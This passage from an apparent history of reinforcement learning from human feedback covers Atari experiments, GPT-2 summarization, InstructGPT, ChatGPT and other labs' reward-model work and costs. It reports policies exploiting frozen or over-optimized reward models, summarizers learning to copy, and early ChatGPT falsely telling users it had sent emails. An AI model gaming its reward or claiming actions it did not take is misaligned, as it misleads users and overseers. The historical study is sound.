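With both demonstrations and comparisons, the policy beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and did better than humans on Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. Half of nine hours is worth about $33 at the minimum wage, so the more important gain was in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where policies trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Demonstrations hurt performance somewhat on Enduro, where the expert had played rather poorly.

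Contractors' answers produced clearly worse results than the program's on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better results only on BeamRider. Mistakes were part of the problem. Ibarz and colleagues found that 5 to 10% of the human labels were wrong. They had kept the 2017 assumption that 10% of answers are random, which implies only 5% mistakes because random answers are right half the time. For most games, this amount of error made little difference.

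Labelers also tried to steer the policy, which had worked on Enduro in 2017 but backfired here. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized dying, although it does not lower the game's score, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit when play restarted.

Ibarz and colleagues then tested whether a finished reward model could train a new policy without more labeling, by freezing the reward model from a successful run and training a policy on it from scratch. This did not work significantly better than collecting comparisons during training in any game, and it worked much worse on the three games that are hard to explore. The policies found behavior that the reward model rated highly but lowered the real score. When labeling continued, people could mark such behavior down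 as soon as it became common, and the researchers saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. At least on those games, a laboratory could not pay for a reward model once and reuse it for every new policy.

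## How was the method carried over to language models?

Christiano wanted to repeat the 2017 experiment with language models, which he considered the most important setting for studying the method. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT models, helped him build a prototype. It used an LSTM, an older type of network, because the transformer design behind modern language models had not come out yet. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

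Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time and was even more convinced that language was the right domain. He hoped to start with human feedback and move on to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which made the better case. In 2018 he started a larger team to train language models on human feedback.

Christiano had planned to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, and hoped to have a prototype of one of his schemes for AI-assisted judging by the end of that year. He later said both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic. The team had to build a lot of software for training large language models, while colleagues were still developing GPT-2, the model the team would use.

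The team published its first results in September 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano led the team through a second paper in 2020, after which he thought the method was ready for use in products. Some members began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, his co-author on the 2017 paper, took over the team. Most of this history comes from Christiano's recollections, written years later.

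### Style took few labels

For the first paper, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labelers read a piece of text and chose the best of four outputs. Reading the text takes time, so offering four outputs instead of two gets more information from each reading. The reward model's prediction extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options:

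P(labeler chooses output i) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)].

Under Luce's rule, a labeler choosing among four outputs with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 should pick the first about 53% of the time. The rule fits badly when some options are near-copies of each other, as several outputs from one model can be. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million votes on chatbots' answers and found that people choose between two versions of the same model more decisively than the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. When the formula gives one version a 70% chance of winning, that version actually wins about 76% of the time. They suggest that the formula misleads reward models in the same way, but only as a hypothesis.

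In an earlier version of OpenAI's system, labelers rated outputs from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues abandoned this because they could not easily tell good labelers from bad ones. Two good labelers might use the scale differently, and when most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless labeler could pass the checks with a simple strategy. Labelers also changed their standards during training as the policy's outputs changed.

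Two of the paper's four tasks were about style. The policy added about a sentence to a book excerpt, and labelers chose the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. Each task needed only 5,000 labels, about as many as one Atari game. After training on these labels, the policy was preferred to the original GPT-2 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 labels brought no clear improvement.

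The researchers also trained a policy without labelers, using as its reward the score from a classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews to recognize positive text. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time. GPT-2's pretraining may explain why so few labels were enough, since Radford had shown in 2017 that a language model can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples.

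### Summaries that copied

The other two tasks were to summarize news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Both datasets came with human-written summaries. The news summaries were highlights from the CNN and Daily Mail websites, and the Reddit summaries were the short "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") that users had added to their own posts. The main policies used 60,000 labels each. Labelers preferred the policies' summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news.

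These scores were suspiciously high. The policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, as the table shows. The copying rates come from OpenAI's 2019 blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*. The researchers judged accuracy themselves on 30 summaries from each dataset.

| Model | Sentences copied whole, Reddit | Sentences copied whole, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
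|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The models that wrote their own sentences often swapped names or combined facts wrongly, while a sentence copied from the source usually stays true. The researchers had told labelers to penalize false statements but not copying. The trained policy was selective about what it copied, and the researchers called such policies "smart copiers". It copied a Reddit post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "so".

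Labelers ranked the copies above summaries written by people, even though the researchers read the human-written summaries and found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI concluded that labelers wanted to work quickly, so they checked whether a summary copied the source and chose it if it did. The reward model learned this preference, and the policy learned to satisfy it. Labelers even preferred the first three sentences of the text, copied by a rule that needs no training, to the trained policy's summaries, choosing them 55% of the time on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

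Later evidence suggests that the labelers had good reason to prefer copied sentences for news articles. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues again found that labelers, this time closely trained, preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its highlights. They examined 20 cases in which this preference was strong. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights included information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable. On Reddit posts, however, the 2020 labelers rated simple copying poorly, so the explanation that labelers took a shortcut is more plausible for those posts.

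Collecting more labels of the same kind did not reliably help. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60% of comparisons. On news, the 60,000-label policy lost to one trained on 15,000 in 53% of comparisons. These results are noisy because each policy came from a single training run, and repeating runs with human labelers would have been expensive.

### Labels within half an hour

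Scale AI supplied the labels. Ziegler and colleagues at first believed that people had to judge the policy's latest outputs throughout training, as in 2017, so they needed labels quickly. OpenAI typically received them about 30 minutes after the policy had written the text. According to *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week with low-latency, high-quality human preference labeling*, a promotional case study by Scale AI, the company's workers could supply about 5,000 labels an hour. At that rate, 60,000 labels take 12 hours, so the number of labels did not limit the project.

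Fast collection made it hard to check quality. Scale first had a few trusted labelers answer a set of test questions, then mixed these into its freelancers' work and removed those who did badly. But the test questions used text from the original GPT-2. As the policy changed, its outputs looked less like that text, so freelancers could tell which questions were tests. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's answers could already have been used to train the reward model. The test questions and discarded answers also cost money, but the published label counts include neither. In a short training run, these uncounted answers could easily outnumber the labels that the researchers used.

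To measure the quality of the labels afterwards, two of the paper's authors answered 100 of the questions from each of two tasks. They agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Ziegler and colleagues report in the main text that the authors agreed with the labelers 38% of the time on happy continuations and 46% of the time on Reddit summaries. In the appendix, they instead give those figures for agreement between labelers, and 44% and 38% for agreement between labelers and authors. In both versions, labelers agreed with the authors less than half the time.

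Live collection also made the software harder to build. A single system had to gather labels, retrain the reward model and train the policy, and a bug in any part could ruin the run. The researchers often had to switch off live collection to find a fault. Live collection did seem to improve the summaries, though it made no difference on the style tasks. About 65% of the time, labelers preferred summaries from the policy trained with live collection to those from a policy trained on 60,000 labels collected in advance.

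One bug reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because it also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for moving away from natural text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty itself, so the penalty still worked as intended, and the policy learned to write fluent English that labelers would rate as low as possible. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time, so they discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a run, as Toyota workers can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

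OpenAI released its code for a smaller version of GPT-2, but an outsider who tried it on music between November 2019 and January 2020 had little success. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes 23 rounds of training with about 7,400 ratings. The trained model's pieces won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons with the original's. The author suspected that there were too few ratings, but also lost time because of a rule in the code. OpenAI's researchers had given a fixed reward of −1 to any output without a period in the right place, in order to get complete sentences. The musical notation hardly ever used periods, so every piece received −1 and the model had nothing to learn from.

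### Reusing old ratings

Böhm, Gao and colleagues, a group in Germany and Israel, worked at the same time as OpenAI's team. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), they avoided the cost of collecting new training labels by using ratings that other researchers had already published. Five people had rated each of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles.

Summarization systems at the time often used as their reward ROUGE, a score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Böhm and colleagues found that more than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores did not get good human ratings. They trained a small reward model on top of BERT, Google's pretrained language model, and used it in place of ROUGE in an existing system. The average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 on a three-point scale.

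Only three people rated these summaries, which covered 20 articles, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The task was also easier than OpenAI's. Reinforcement learning trained the policy only to choose which sentences to take from the article, and a separate model rephrased them. Such a policy has fewer ways to exploit a weak reward model than one that writes freely.

### Investing in the labelers

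Ziegler and colleagues thought poor label quality had limited their results, and that rushing to collect the labels had made the quality worse. For the 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues therefore worked in batches. They sent labelers a large set of comparisons, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, trained new policies and sent out another batch. The first reward model was trained on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on 64,832. Labelers now chose between two summaries instead of four.

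The researchers also took over much of the labelers' management. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that they hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, so labelers had less reason to rush. Neither the paper nor the blog post gives the hourly rate.

The researchers began by making many comparisons themselves and discussing their disagreements with a few labelers. They then wrote instructions for a larger group. During paid training, new labelers sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Later they held office hours and video calls to discuss difficult cases, and dismissed the weakest performers.

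Labelers also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. This revealed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. It also forced labelers to read each summary properly instead of just checking it for copied sentences.

On one set of summaries, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019, when labelers chose among four options. In 2019 the labelers had agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other, but by 2020 that gap had disappeared. Across all the training data, the estimated agreement was lower, at 73%.

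The researchers had to work on label quality before and during the labeling, because cleaning the data afterwards did not work. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and leaving out answers that labelers were unsure about made it worse. Taking the majority view of three labelers would have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected just one answer per comparison to get more comparisons.

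### What the 2020 policies achieved

Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on summaries written by Reddit users, then trained them with human feedback. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the users' own 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised fine-tuning, and about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback.

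Some of this improvement came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit. Adjusting for length lowered the larger policy's score from 70% to 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

The summaries by Reddit users were also easy to beat, since people had written them quickly for their own posts. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave them a perfect overall score 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the larger policy. The policy wrote better summaries than the average Reddit user but still made mistakes, including false statements.

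A more serious weakness in the evidence is that the supervised models learned from summaries that cost nothing to collect, while the other policies benefited from thousands of hours of paid labeling. A fair test would have spent the same amount on well-written summaries for supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this but considered the test too expensive. Their results therefore show that adding human feedback helped a great deal, but not that comparisons were the best use of the labelers' time.

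The training carried over to a different kind of text. Without further training, the larger policy summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though its summaries were much shorter. A laboratory could therefore get some benefit from the same labels on a related task.

### How far to trust the reward model

The researchers also tested how far they could optimize a policy before over-optimization set in. They trained several policies against an earlier reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and labelers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit users.

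At first, moving away from the starting model improved the summaries. As the policies moved further away, labelers liked their summaries less, although the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. In an example from OpenAI, a 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The over-optimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and soon includes swearing.

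The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 14 from its starting model, measured with natural logarithms. For a 48-token summary, this means the policy was typically about a third more likely than the starting model to choose each token it wrote. One policy in the test moved much further, reaching a divergence of 250, which made it typically about 180 times as likely as the starting model to choose each token.

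ROUGE had the same problem. When Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model to choose. The reward model trained on human comparisons was therefore a better target than ROUGE, but they still had to limit how far they optimized the policy against it. Finding the right limit took additional training runs and more labeling.

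### The new balance of costs

The 2020 project used 64,832 comparisons, roughly as many labels as one of the 2019 summarization policies used, but each label took far more work. Stiennon and colleagues say only that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". Even 2,000 hours would mean almost two minutes per comparison, compared with a few seconds for the Atari clips. Each thousand hours would cost $7,250 at the US minimum wage, before the labeling companies' fees.

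More comparisons would have improved the reward model only slowly. Doubling their number raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 would add a little over three points.

Training the larger policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, compared with roughly one for an Atari run in 2017. At $3 an hour, about the price of renting a data-center GPU in 2020, this would cost around $23,000. The policy wrote a million summaries, and PPO went over each batch four times, so the rule of thumb for counting operations gives about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. Pretraining a model of this size on the 200 to 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used takes between 90 and 140 petaflop/s-days. Since the reinforcement learning run took 320 GPU-days to do so little computation, each chip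 did useful work at only a small fraction of its rated speed, and better engineering could have made the run much cheaper.

Researchers' time was probably the largest expense. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" credits six people besides Christiano with the main work, which took much of the year after the 2019 paper. If each spent only half a year on it, at an annual salary of $100,000, the total would be $300,000. That is a guess, but it is several times the cost of the final training run and probably more than the labelers' wages. Some of the work was exploration that nobody would need to repeat. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for choosing which summaries to label, and they thought a simpler procedure would probably give the same results.

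OpenAI argued that human feedback was more cost-effective than building larger models, at least for getting a high-quality model for a specific task. This is plausible if we count only computing. Pretraining the supervised model that lost to the 1.3-billion-parameter policy takes about 180 to 270 petaflop/s-days, ten times as much as pretraining the smaller model, and the larger model also needs more computing every time someone uses it. But the argument leaves out the cost of labelers and researchers, which is hard to justify for a single task like summarizing Reddit posts and much easier for a model that many people use for many tasks.

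## What did it take to build InstructGPT and ChatGPT?

OpenAI already had paying customers for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model with 175 billion parameters that outside developers had been able to use since 2020 through an online interface called the API. But GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, so a customer who wanted names for a baby boy might type a heading, two names and the number 3, and let the model continue the list. OpenAI's alignment team set out to make the model respond to plain requests. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led the project, and the InstructGPT paper marks nine of its twenty authors as the main contributors.

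### Prompts from customers

Ouyang and colleagues needed examples of instructions, but customers rarely typed them because GPT-3 didn't follow them well. The team therefore asked labelers to write some. Labelers invented tasks, and for some they also wrote several worked examples, such as tweets marked as positive or negative. They based other prompts on uses people had described when applying for API access. To protect the applicants' privacy, a separate labeler first turned the applications into vague descriptions.

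OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model by supervised fine-tuning on answers to these prompts, and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers now had a reason to type instructions, and they supplied most of the later prompts for free. OpenAI took customer prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where it notified users that it might train future versions on their text. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information, and kept no more than about 200 prompts per customer.

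| Training stage | What labelers did | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total for training | Held back for validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Wrote an answer | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | 1,653 |
| Reward model | Ranked 4 to 9 outputs | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | 17,887 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | 16,185 |

The last column includes labelers' rankings of outputs for almost 18,000 prompts that the researchers used only to check the reward model, more than half as many as they used to train it.

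The written answers took less work than their number suggests. The researchers made several training examples from a single labeler-written instruction by varying the worked examples that came with it. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for labelers' own prompts and 88 for customers'. Together they total about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels.

Nearly half of the prompts for the reward model asked for new text, such as an advertisement or a story. About 4% asked for summaries, the task OpenAI's human feedback researchers had focused on in 2019 and 2020. About 96% of the data was in English. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that had started with its employees' contacts, so the prompts came from a fairly narrow group.

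### Forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, half as many as for its 2020 work on summaries. The work was more delicate than summarizing Reddit posts, because customers' prompts could be offensive or ask for something harmful. The researchers screened applicants by measuring how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better. The researchers also graded applicants' answers to some awkward prompts on a seven-point scale. They aimed for at least 75% agreement and a grade of six, but relied on their own judgment for the final choice.

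The researchers wanted labelers who could recognize offensive speech about many groups. They could not legally hire by demographic, so they asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Of the 19 labelers who later answered a survey, most were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Seventeen said they were paid fairly, though the paper does not give the rate.

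The screened labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired without a screening test to judge the finished models, agreed 77% of the time. The screening therefore doesn't seem to have made labelers more consistent, although the two groups did different work and the test was also meant to find people who would notice harmful text. To save money, the researchers usually had only one person judge each comparison, so they could not tell which judgments were disputed.

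The labelers rewarded outputs according to instructions that changed during the project. When they produced training data, they were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and avoiding harm, but when they evaluated the final models, they were told to put truthfulness and avoiding harm first. Ouyang and colleagues say they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but had not yet decided when a model should refuse a request.

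The instructions also told labelers to reward humility about uncertain answers. The researchers suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge on easy questions. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

### Many comparisons from one reading

For the reward model, labelers scored each output, answered yes-or-no questions about it (for example, whether it gave harmful advice), and then ranked all the outputs for the same prompt. Ranking five outputs gives ten comparisons, because the top output beats four others, the second beats three, the third beats two and the fourth beats one. Comparing the outputs two at a time would mean reading the prompt ten times and each output four times, instead of reading everything once.

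Ranking K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four outputs give 6 and nine give 36. Without ties, the 33,207 training prompts would have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Even the lower figure is about three times the number in the 2020 summarization project.

These comparisons contain less information than the same number of separate ones. Once the labeler has put B above D and D above A, B must also be above A. Five outputs can be arranged in only 120 orders, so ranking them conveys at most log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits, about as much as seven yes-or-no answers. For nine outputs, the 36 comparisons contain at most 18.5 bits.

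This overlap made the reward model overfit when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together. Within a single pass through the data, it fitted the training examples too closely to predict new ones well. Each output appeared in up to eight comparisons, so the model in effect trained on it up to eight times. The researchers solved the problem by processing all the comparisons for a prompt in one step and averaging the penalty over them. This also saved compute, because the model had to score each output only once.

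In a test, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by labelers whose judgments they had trained on, and 70% of those made by other labelers. Labelers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the models had little room to do better.

The researchers used a reward model and a value network with 6 billion parameters each, even for the 175-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model might have predicted somewhat better, but its training was unstable and reinforcement learning would have needed much more computation. By the rule of thumb for counting operations, the smaller networks roughly halve the computation per sampled token compared with using four networks of 175 billion parameters.

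### Repairing lost abilities

During reinforcement learning, the policy generated 256,000 outputs, about eight for each of the customers' prompts. The trained policies did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP (answering questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending to a description), and French-to-English translation.

Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax", and worry that it gives developers a reason to skip the training. To reduce the loss, the researchers kept training the policy on ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data while PPO was raising its reward. They named this version PPO-ptx, and it maximizes

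E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)].

The first average is of the reward with its KL penalty, and covers customers' prompts x and the policy's outputs y. The second covers passages z of pretraining text. It rises when the policy gives those passages a higher probability, which is also the goal of pretraining. The constant γ sets the weight of the second average. For InstructGPT, the researchers set γ to 27.8 and β to 0.02.

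The researchers also tried the simpler solution of a larger KL penalty, but it substantially reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. One likely reason is that the KL penalty only measures changes in how the policy answers customers' prompts, while pretraining text is far more varied. PPO-ptx reduced the drops in score on every test and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Labelers liked its outputs about as much as those of the version trained without pretraining text.

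This repair, meant to preserve abilities that GPT-3 already had, probably used most of the compute in the final stage. The researchers drew eight pretraining passages for each output the policy generated, or about 2 million passages. If each filled the model's window of about 2,000 tokens, training on them would have taken around 50 of the run's 60 petaflop/s-days.

### What the compute figures leave out

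| Training run, 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

These figures each cover one successful run of the largest model. Ouyang and colleagues tried five learning rates (settings for how strongly each example changes the model) for supervised fine-tuning at that size. If each trial ran to the end, the search took about 25 petaflop/s-days instead of 4.9. They also trained models with 1.3 billion and 6 billion parameters, the reward model, and versions without pretraining text. They write that their data collection and training, including experimental runs, cost "a fraction" of what OpenAI spent to train GPT-3, but they don't say what fraction.

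People probably cost more than the final training run. At $150 per petaflop/s-day, the rough price on recent chips, 60 petaflop/s-days cost $9,000. Even at ten times that price, to allow for older chips and the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, the run would cost $90,000. The paper describes the contractors as working full-time, but doesn't record for how long. Forty people working for three months would earn about $145,000 at the US minimum wage. Christiano, one of the nine main authors, left OpenAI at the start of 2021. If the other eight each spent half a year on the project at an annual salary of $100,000, that adds $400,000.

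The $635,000 total depends heavily on guesses about time and pay. At the same price, GPT-3's pretraining would cost about $5.5 million, so the InstructGPT estimate is about 12% of that. This share is modest, but it is seven times the share for compute alone. OpenAI could spread the cost over all its API customers, and it had a reason to pay because labelers strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

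### From instructions to conversation

InstructGPT answered single requests. According to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, ChatGPT came from a different group, the reinforcement learning team under John Schulman. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and was the lead author of the PPO paper. In 2024 he described ChatGPT's origins to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*.

His team had built WebGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web. People usually want to ask follow-up questions, so the team decided that the next version should hold a conversation. The team started from GPT-3.5, which finished pretraining in early 2022, and spent most of that year on the chat assistant. At first the assistant could also browse the web, but the team gave browsing less attention once it saw how much the model already knew.

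Chat was a side project for much of 2022. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort still went into the instruction-following models it offered through the API. When GPT-4 finished pretraining in August, staff fine-tuned it with the methods used for those models, and Schulman recalls that people forgot about chat for a while. His team kept working on chat and eventually combined the instruction data with its own conversations.

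According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), the team trained ChatGPT with the same method as InstructGPT, apart from small differences in how labelers produced the data. For supervised fine-tuning, labelers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could use suggestions from a model. The team mixed these conversations with InstructGPT's data, which it had converted into dialogue form. To collect comparisons, it randomly selected chatbot messages from labelers' conversations with the chatbot and generated several alternatives to each for labelers to rank. It then trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times.

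Schulman thought the chat format made labeling easier. Instruction models had to continue a text in a helpful way, a task he considered poorly defined for both the model and the labelers. In chat, he thought, labelers knew better what to reward because most people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should behave. This is his impression from building the system, and he gave no agreement rates to support it.

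Some corrections needed very little data. Early versions of the model claimed that they could send an email or call an Uber, and told users they had done so. The team added examples in which the assistant explained that it couldn't do such things. Schulman remembered that about 30 examples were enough, and that the model also became more honest about abilities they didn't mention.

ChatGPT was still often wordy at launch, partly because labelers preferred longer answers, as they had with summaries in 2020. OpenAI also warned that supervised fine-tuning can train a model to state things it has no basis for. This can happen when a labeler's answer includes a fact that the model never learned in pretraining.

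### How much of this was new?

OpenAI's staff did not regard ChatGPT as a technical breakthrough. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, described it to Will Douglas Heaven as a more polished version of two-year-old technology. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI had shortly before released another instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning. He thought that model would have come fairly close to ChatGPT if it had had a chat interface. The earlier model was good at poetry but worse than ChatGPT at getting facts right and recognizing its own limits.

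Patel asked whether an outside developer could have built ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models. Schulman thought someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. It is hard to train a model to match answers it would not have written itself, even excellent ones. Without reinforcement learning, the developer would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs. On this account, a good chatbot required repeated human correction, and reinforcement learning was one of at least two ways to use those corrections.

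In remarks quoted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman later said that with full hindsight, a few people could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. His estimate covers the whole model, including pretraining, so we can infer little from it about the cost of human feedback. It does imply that much of OpenAI's spending went into finding out what would work.

Building the product took far less time than building the model. Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT*, an interview with Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, describes a ten-day sprint before the launch in November 2022. In a podcast episode from OpenAI (2025), Turley recalled discussions about whether two more weeks of training would produce a better model. He was glad they hadn't waited, because the team learned a lot from users' reactions. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, recalled that its chief scientist,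 Ilya Sutskever, asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch and found only about five of the answers acceptable.

### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI released no paper on ChatGPT comparable to the one on InstructGPT. The launch post doesn't give the model's size, the compute used, or the number of labelers, conversations, rankings or training rounds. It credits 87 people, including nine of the InstructGPT authors, but the list also includes engineers who built the website and the training systems, and it doesn't show how long anyone worked on the project.

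If ChatGPT was the size of GPT-3 and went through three rounds of reinforcement learning at InstructGPT's 60 petaflop/s-days each, that training took 180 petaflop/s-days, or about 5% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. This is a rough guess, and both assumptions could easily be wrong. The labor can't be estimated the same way, because labelers need more time to write a conversation than a 38-token answer and OpenAI did not say how many conversations they wrote.

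## How did other laboratories adopt the method, and at what scale?

OpenAI published little about how it trained ChatGPT, but three other laboratories described their own assistants in detail. The first was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes its general-purpose assistant. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that can search the web. Meta then collected far more human judgments than either laboratory for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023).

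| Work | Laboratory | Human judgments used to train reward models | Largest policy, in parameters | Reinforcement learning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | OpenAI | 60,000 choices among four outputs, per summary task | 774 million | PPO |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI | 64,832 comparisons | 6.7 billion | PPO |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | OpenAI | 33,207 rankings, or about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons | 175 billion | PPO |
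| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Anthropic | About 162,000 comparisons | 52 billion | PPO |
| Glaese and colleagues, 2022 | DeepMind | 73,273 choices, or about 145,000 comparisons, and 14,576 rated conversations | 70 billion | Advantage actor-critic |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Meta | 1,418,091 comparisons | 70 billion | Rejection sampling, then PPO |

These totals are only a rough guide to human effort. Sparrow's labelers usually picked the best of four responses, and each choice counts as three comparisons. About a third of DeepMind's choices came from an earlier project, GopherCite, which answered questions with quotations from web pages. Meta's labelers judged longer material. Its examples averaged 799 tokens, including the earlier conversation, compared with 252 in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

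The dataset a laboratory releases can also differ from the one it used for training. Meta counted 176,625 comparisons in OpenAI's public summarization data, nearly three times the number used to train the 2020 reward model. The public dataset is presumably larger because it includes judgments collected for evaluation.

### People and papers

Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, had moved to Anthropic. Amodei led the building and testing of its reinforcement learning system, and Brown led the engineering. Jared Kaplan, who conceived and led the project, had been a lead author on OpenAI's scaling laws paper.

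But the people who did most of the hands-on work had not co-written OpenAI's 2017, 2019 or 2020 papers on human feedback. Yuntao Bai ran most of the reinforcement learning experiments, and Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the training software and implemented PPO. They followed the procedure that Stiennon and colleagues published. Bai and colleagues say they had little experience of applying reinforcement learning to large language models, and that stable training depends on many tricks that people find only by experiment. The former OpenAI staff brought conviction and general expertise, but apparently not a complete training procedure.

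DeepMind had helped to develop the method in 2017. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language team, was the last-listed author of DeepMind's Sparrow paper. Sparrow's reward models had the same form as those of Ziegler and colleagues, and its cycle of collecting data and retraining followed the 2020 summarization work.

Meta is the clearest case of the method spreading through publication. Its researchers took their basic reward model formula from the InstructGPT paper and their PPO procedure from the 2020 summarization paper. While Meta's own labelers were getting started, the researchers trained their first reward models on about 1.5 million publicly available comparisons, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. They later kept this data in the mixture because it did no visible harm.

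### Collecting the comparisons

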